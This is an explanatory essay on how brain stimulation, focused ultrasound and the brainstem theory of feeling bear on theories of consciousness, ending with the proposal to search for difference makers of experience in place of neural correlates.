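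Fox, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation*, mapped what 67 patients reported after stimulation at a total of 1,537 sites in the cortex. They compared the reports with each site's place in the brain's networks, which range from those that handle sensation and movement to those involved in abstract thought. Stimulating the sensory and movement networks often produced an effect, usually a simple one such as a flash or a twitch. Effects became rarer, more varied and more complex towards the networks involved in abstract thought. *How intracranial brain stimulation affects conscious experience*, an account of how the study came about, describes a puzzling pattern of "silent" and "responsive" regions and notes that the abstract-thought networks occupy much of the frontal lobe.

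The contrast is awkward for workspace theory and for versions of higher-order theory that depend on the prefrontal cortex. If prefrontal activity is part of every conscious experience, forcing it to change should often change what a person experiences. Dehaene could reply with an argument from his defence after Cogitate, that prefrontal neurons for different contents are intermingled. In early visual cortex, neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring places in the visual field, so even a crude current produces something like a natural signal. In the prefrontal cortex, the same current would excite neurons for many different contents at once and produce a meaningless pattern.

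This reply is reasonable, but it means that the lack of reported experience when the prefrontal cortex is stimulated is weak evidence either way. Miller's problem of redundancy also weakens the evidence, because a region can be part of an experience even if disturbing a small patch of it changes nothing. Responses in sensory cortex are ambiguous too, since a flash might appear only after the signal has spread forwards and ignited the workspace. The contrast between the two regions gives some support to theories that place experience in sensory areas, but less than calling the prefrontal cortex "silent" suggests.

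The map is also uneven, because occipital and parietal regions often get too few electrodes, as Stockart and colleagues note.

### Pain and the brainstem

Cortical stimulation rarely produces pain. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* reports that Mazzola and colleagues analysed 4,160 stimulations in 164 patients with epilepsy and found that only 60, about 1.4%, were painful. In *Brainstem Theory of Consciousness*, published in The Neuroscientist in August 2026, the neuroscientists Marshall Devor and Mark Baron conclude from this that feeling begins in the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord.

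Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, explains that Devor and Baron separate the contents of awareness, such as sights and memories, from the basic feeling of being someone, which they call the "me inside". Closing the eyes and blocking the ears removes much of the content but leaves this feeling intact. Devor and Baron's proposal is about the feeling. They treat pain as its clearest example and base several of their arguments on it.

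- Stimulating sensory areas of the cortex can make people see lights or hear sounds, but stimulation seldom makes them feel pain, even in areas that normally process it.
- Epileptic seizures, which are a kind of natural stimulation, seldom begin with pain. Baron and Devor made this point in an earlier statement of the argument, *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem*.
- Damage to the cortex often leaves pain intact. A 2015 case study described a patient with extensive damage to the areas that researchers most associate with pain, who still felt it.
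- Vision, hearing and smell each have a well-defined area of cortex, while pain has none, as Starr (2026), in *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness*, reports.

In *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience*, Baron, Minert and Devor (2025) argue that recognising a face takes a great deal of computation, whereas the message of pain is simply to fight or flee and is available as soon as the signal reaches the central nervous system. They suggest that raw consciousness emerged with pain, and that the cortex evolved much later and began sending its results to circuits that already produced feeling.

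The figure of 1.4% makes the argument from stimulation look stronger than it is. Surgeons can also produce flashes only from certain parts of the cortex, so a fair comparison would set the rate of pain in the areas most likely to produce it against the rate of flashes in visual areas. The painful responses clustered in a small region around the posterior insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain. Stimulating the cortex did cause pain in those 60 cases, and Devor and Baron would have to say that the signal travelled down to the brainstem first. If pain depends on a particular pattern across many areas, a current at one site would rarely reproduce it, just as a current in the prefrontal cortex would rarely reproduce a thought.

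In 2001 Devor and a colleague injected minute amounts of an anaesthetic into one part of the brainstem in rats, and the animals became unresponsive, as if under general anaesthesia. Baron and Devor (2023), in *From molecule to oblivion*, report that such injections work only at this site. Destroying the neurons there makes animals relatively insensitive to the same drugs given through the bloodstream.

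These results show that a few neurons can switch off responsiveness, and probably consciousness, but not that consciousness arises in those neurons. In Miller's terms, the site could be the sixth block, which brings down the tower because it supports the blocks that make up the experience. The second finding even counts against locating consciousness at that exact site. Animals that resist anaesthesia still respond, so if they are conscious, they are conscious without those neurons. Devor and Baron could answer that feeling arises elsewhere in the brainstem and that this site only controls it.

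*Towards a comparative science of emotion* calls the brainstem view a distinct minority position and says most researchers treat upper brainstem activity as an enabling condition for experience. Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* frames the dispute as whether the deeper structures are a power supply for the cortex or can sustain basic consciousness by themselves. Anaesthetising the brainstem cannot settle this, because consciousness would be lost in either case.

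Better evidence would come from people with a brainstem but no cortex. Children with hydranencephaly are born with much of the upper brain missing, yet some of them respond to familiar people, show preferences and behave as if they feel joy or pain. If the brainstem only supported the cortex, it should not produce this behaviour without one, so these cases challenge cortical theories. But some of these children keep remnants of cortex, and Starr notes that behaviour alone cannot establish experience.

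As a linking hypothesis, the proposal is mainly about where feeling begins. Devor and Baron give reasons for placing its origin low in the brain, and a plausible account of why feeling would benefit an animal. But these don't explain why brainstem neurons should feel anything if cortical neurons on their own do not.

### Ultrasound aimed at the thalamus

In *Electrophysiological Brain Connectivity and Subjective States Evoked by Electrical Stimulation*, Pantis, Togo and colleagues (2026) used implanted electrodes to stimulate the middle of the thalamus. Only patients who need these electrodes receive them, so researchers need another method to reach the thalamus in healthy people. Magnetic pulses through the skull are too imprecise and do not go deep enough.

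Focused ultrasound can reach structures deep in the brain. A device on the head sends sound waves to a small spot, where the changing pressure alters how neurons fire, probably by opening channels in their membranes that respond to mechanical force. The smallest possible focus is about one wavelength across. Sound travels through tissue at about 1,500 metres per second, so at 500,000 cycles per second the wavelength is 3 millimetres. Higher frequencies would give a smaller focus, but the skull absorbs more of the sound.

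*Role of thalamus in human conscious perception* (2025), a study in Nature Communications, used ultrasound to find out which parts of the thalamus affect seeing. Healthy volunteers tried to recognise objects in images near the threshold of visibility while the researchers aimed ultrasound at the front or back of the thalamus, and at its upper or lower part.

A volunteer who reports more objects during stimulation might be seeing better or might just be more willing to say "yes". Signal detection theory distinguishes these possibilities by also counting false alarms, which are reports of an object when there is none. The invented figures below show how.

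| | Reports an object when there is one | Reports an object when there is none | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without stimulation | 69% | 31% | 1.0 |
| More willing to say "yes" | 84% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Better at telling the images apart | 84% | 31% | 1.5 |

Sensitivity is z(hits) − z(false alarms), where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For example, z is 1 for 84%, 0 for 50% and −0.5 for 31%. The volunteer reports the same number of real objects in the second and third rows, but sensitivity has risen only in the third.

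In the study, sensitivity rose when the researchers aimed ultrasound at the lower front part of the thalamus (the ventral anterior thalamus) and kept it on for a relatively large share of the time. A shift in bias alone would not have changed sensitivity. The size of the gain was related to the mix of two cell types at the stimulated spot: "core" cells, which send signals to particular areas of cortex, and "matrix" cells, which spread them widely. The same kind of ultrasound also made people worse at sorting objects into categories, wherever in the thalamus the researchers aimed it.

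The ventral anterior thalamus connects strongly with frontal and parietal networks, so a workspace theorist might take the finding as support. But the thalamus could instead be improving attention or the quality of the signal that reaches visual cortex, either of which would be a prerequisite for seeing. Greater sensitivity means that a person's answers carry more information about the image, but it does not measure how the image looked to them.

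*Targeting central thalamus with transcranial ultrasound reduces arousal in healthy volunteers* (Hopkins, Cain and colleagues, 2026) compared ultrasound stimulation of two nearby parts of the thalamus. The central thalamus connects the brainstem with the cortex, and earlier work linked it to wakefulness. The pulvinar, at the back, seems to help direct visual attention. Each of the 27 volunteers had central stimulation, pulvinar stimulation and a sham session on separate days, in varying order. A session had ten half-minute blocks of pulsed ultrasound, with about 15 seconds of sound in total. Hopkins and colleagues chose settings that earlier research had classed as suppressing neurons.

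Before and after each session, the volunteers spent ten minutes pressing a button whenever a counter appeared on a screen. Central stimulation slowed their responses by 8.6 milliseconds compared with the sham session, and their slowest tenth of responses by 18 milliseconds. The odds of a lapse in attention rose by 64%. The average delay is small, but it is about as much as people slow down over six or seven extra minutes of this task, at about 1.3 milliseconds per minute. Pulvinar stimulation had no such effect.

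In a second task, volunteers had to detect targets on either side of the screen. After central stimulation, they missed more targets on both sides. After pulvinar stimulation, on the side opposite the stimulated half of the brain, they detected fewer of the targets that appeared in the expected place and responded more slowly to those that appeared in an unexpected place. Because stimulating two nearby sites had different effects, the device's noise and the volunteers' expectations are unlikely to explain the results.

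This is good evidence that the central thalamus helps keep people alert, but not evidence that experience arises there. All the volunteers remained awake and kept doing the tasks, and their slower reactions don't show whether the counter looked any different to them. Being awake is a background condition for any particular experience, so the central thalamus may only help maintain that condition, as the brainstem does on the majority view.

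### A roadmap for ultrasound experiments

In *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception*, Freeman, Odegaard and colleagues (2025) propose using ultrasound to find which brain structures can produce a conscious perception by themselves and which only process sensory information unconsciously. In a 2026 essay, *The Tantalizing Possibility Of Locating Consciousness In The Brain*, Freeman writes that finding structures of the first kind would be one of the most consequential discoveries science could make.

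A roadmap for using ultrasound to study consciousness covers how the method works, what existing tools have shown, and which experiments could fill the gaps. Its questions include whether the prefrontal cortex contributes to conscious perception, whether perception arises in one region or needs activity across the brain, how activity in distant areas combines into one percept, and what deep structures add. Another is whether ultrasound can test workspace theory and integrated information theory. The roadmap is also meant to make the method easier to adopt, because a laboratory needs expensive equipment, safety approval, and scans of each volunteer's head to aim the beam and estimate how much sound gets through the skull.

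The theories described so far imply different results for such experiments.

| Theory | Suppress the prefrontal cortex while a person looks at a picture | Change activity elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace theory | The person should stop seeing the picture consciously, or see it less often | Exciting visual cortex should produce an experience only if the signal ignites the workspace |
| Integrated information theory | The person should see the picture as before | Disabling silent neurons at the back of the cortex should change the experience |
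| Higher-order theory, in its prefrontal version | The person should be less aware of the picture but still guess well what it shows | Exciting visual cortex should not be enough without a representation of seeing |
| Lamme's feedback theory | The person should see the picture as before | Blocking signals from later to earlier visual areas should stop the person seeing |
| Brainstem theory | The basic feeling of being someone should remain | Only changes in the brainstem should remove that feeling |

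The prediction about silent neurons is the hardest to test, because the ultrasound would have to prevent the neurons from firing without affecting anything else. Freeman and colleagues report that results differ too much between studies to say reliably which ultrasound settings excite neurons and which suppress them.

The prefrontal experiments are more practical, but either result would be open to dispute. If people missed more pictures when the prefrontal cortex was suppressed, integrated information theorists could say that suppression had impaired attention or the ability to report. If people still saw the pictures, workspace theorists could say that suppressing an area a few millimetres wide had left most of the workspace working. The experiments would still improve on Cogitate's recordings, because workspace theorists would struggle to explain a finding that thorough suppression of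 the prefrontal cortex made no difference.

Ultrasound is also less precise than its wavelength suggests. The focus can stretch to tens of millimetres along the beam, and the skull distorts it. When researchers aimed ultrasound at the primary visual cortex in an earlier study, volunteers saw a diffuse light rather than a small spot. Freeman and colleagues think that devices with a hundred or more separate sound sources could shrink the focus to about 3 millimetres.

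### When the stimulation spreads

Woodward's definition requires an intervention on N to affect E only through N. Brain stimulation rarely meets this condition, because the stimulated neurons pass signals on to other neurons. *Targeting intracranial electrical stimulation to network regions defined within individuals* (2025) found that electrical stimulation at one site affects a whole network. Ultrasound can change how strongly activity in the target region is linked with activity in other regions.

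Stimulation that spreads beyond its target can make area N look like a cause of E. Suppose that C drives both N and E, and that N has no effect on E. If a pulse aimed at N also activates C on half the trials, E will occur on 90% of those trials and 50% of the rest, or 70% overall, and the experimenter will conclude that N has a moderate effect. If the pulse reaches C on every trial, E will occur 90% of the time, just as it would if N were its cause.

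Researchers can reduce the problem by stimulating a neighbouring site as a control, as Hopkins and colleagues did with the pulvinar. They can also measure where the signals spread. For *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization* (2026), researchers asked 63 patients what they felt when current passed through 660 sites in the cingulate cortex and the precuneus, on the inner surfaces of the brain. In 28 of these patients, they then sent single pulses through the same sites and recorded where the signals went. Knowing the route narrows down the regions that might be responsible, but identifying which one would require stimulating one region while suppressing the others, as Miller proposes.

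The effects of stimulation can also outlast it, which makes them harder to interpret. In one study of monkeys, 40 seconds of ultrasound changed brain activity for more than an hour. Lasting effects let volunteers do a task after the device is off, but they give the rest of the brain time to adjust, so a change in behaviour half an hour later may reflect that adjustment.

### When the evidence is what people say

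In all these experiments, the researcher learns about E from what a person says or does. The percentages in the example of area N are therefore percentages of trials on which the person *reports* E, and stimulation that affected only the report would give the same percentages. This is the report confound again, and here it matters most for sites near the end of the chain from seeing to speaking.

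The insula study included sham trials with no current, kept the patient from knowing which trials were real, and had investigators stay out of the patient's line of sight so that their faces gave no cues. The cingulate study excluded any response that the researchers could not reproduce or that occurred during a seizure. These precautions guard against suggestion and chance, but they cannot show that a patient who sincerely says "I saw a flash" experienced a flash and did not just believe there had been one. Graziano would deny that there is any further difference between the two.

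Combining stimulation with experiments that require no report would help only partly. During some kinds of binocular rivalry, researchers can tell which picture a person is seeing from involuntary eye movements, but they trust this method because the eye movements had matched people's reports. The perturbational complexity index depends on reports in the same indirect way.

### Difference makers in place of correlates

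If stimulation cannot isolate the activity that makes up an experience, perhaps researchers should look for the difference makers of consciousness instead of its neural correlates, as Klein, Hohwy and Bayne (2020) propose in *Explanation in the science of consciousness*. Their proposal builds on Woodward's account of causation, and a difference maker is a factor that would change consciousness if someone intervened on it.

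They argue that researchers already work this way without admitting it. An experimenter who compares seeing a face with seeing a house finds greater activity in the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, and calls it the correlate of seeing faces. But the official definition requires a correlate to be sufficient for the experience, and the comparison cannot show that, because it cancels out everything both experiences need. It identifies the activity that makes the difference between the two.

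Klein and colleagues also think that the search for correlates depends on a doubtful picture of consciousness. They compare this picture to the Lite-Brite, a toy in which children push pegs into a light box to make an image. Each peg glows in its own colour regardless of the others, one peg controls each spot, and a brighter bulb brightens them all equally. They say researchers tend to make three similar assumptions about consciousness.

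- Whether a neural state gives rise to an experience does not depend on what else the person is experiencing.
- Each type of experience has a single neural basis in typical humans.
- Moving from one overall state to another, such as from waking to dreaming, does not change which neural state goes with which experience.

All three could be false. Suppose that forcing N on produces E in 90% of trials when people are awake, but makes no difference when they are dreaming. N then fails as a correlate, unless researchers restrict the definition to waking brains. N still counts as a difference maker, because an intervention can matter in some circumstances and not in others, and researchers would report which.

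Defenders of neural correlates can fairly reply that part of this charge applies to how researchers use the concept, not to its definition. Chalmers's definition already allows an experience to have more than one correlate, and his conditions C could specify that the person is awake. Klein and colleagues have a stronger case against research practice, since researchers who write about "the" neural correlate of an experience rarely test it in more than one state.

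The proposal's main weakness is that too many things make a difference to experience, including the lamp in the room. In the brain, the central thalamus, the ventral anterior thalamus, the brainstem site where anaesthetics act and the visual cortex would all count. Miller would object that this list mixes the prerequisites for an experience with the activity that makes it up, and he thinks the science most needs to distinguish the two.

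Woodward's later work offers a way to rank the items. He contrasts causes that act like an on/off switch with those that act like a radio dial, where each setting gives a different result. The brainstem site looks like a switch, since anaesthetising it removes everything at once. Visual cortex looks more like a dial, because stimulating different places in it makes flashes appear at different places in the visual field. Dial-like causes help with the question of why a person has one experience and not another, and give researchers something definite to measure. But a cause can work like a dial without being part of the experience it controls. The nerves from the eye also work like a dial, and few people think seeing takes place in them.

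Klein and colleagues intend their framework to be neutral about what consciousness is, as the search for correlates was. Even a complete list of difference makers would therefore not settle whether changing one of them causes a change in experience or is itself that change.
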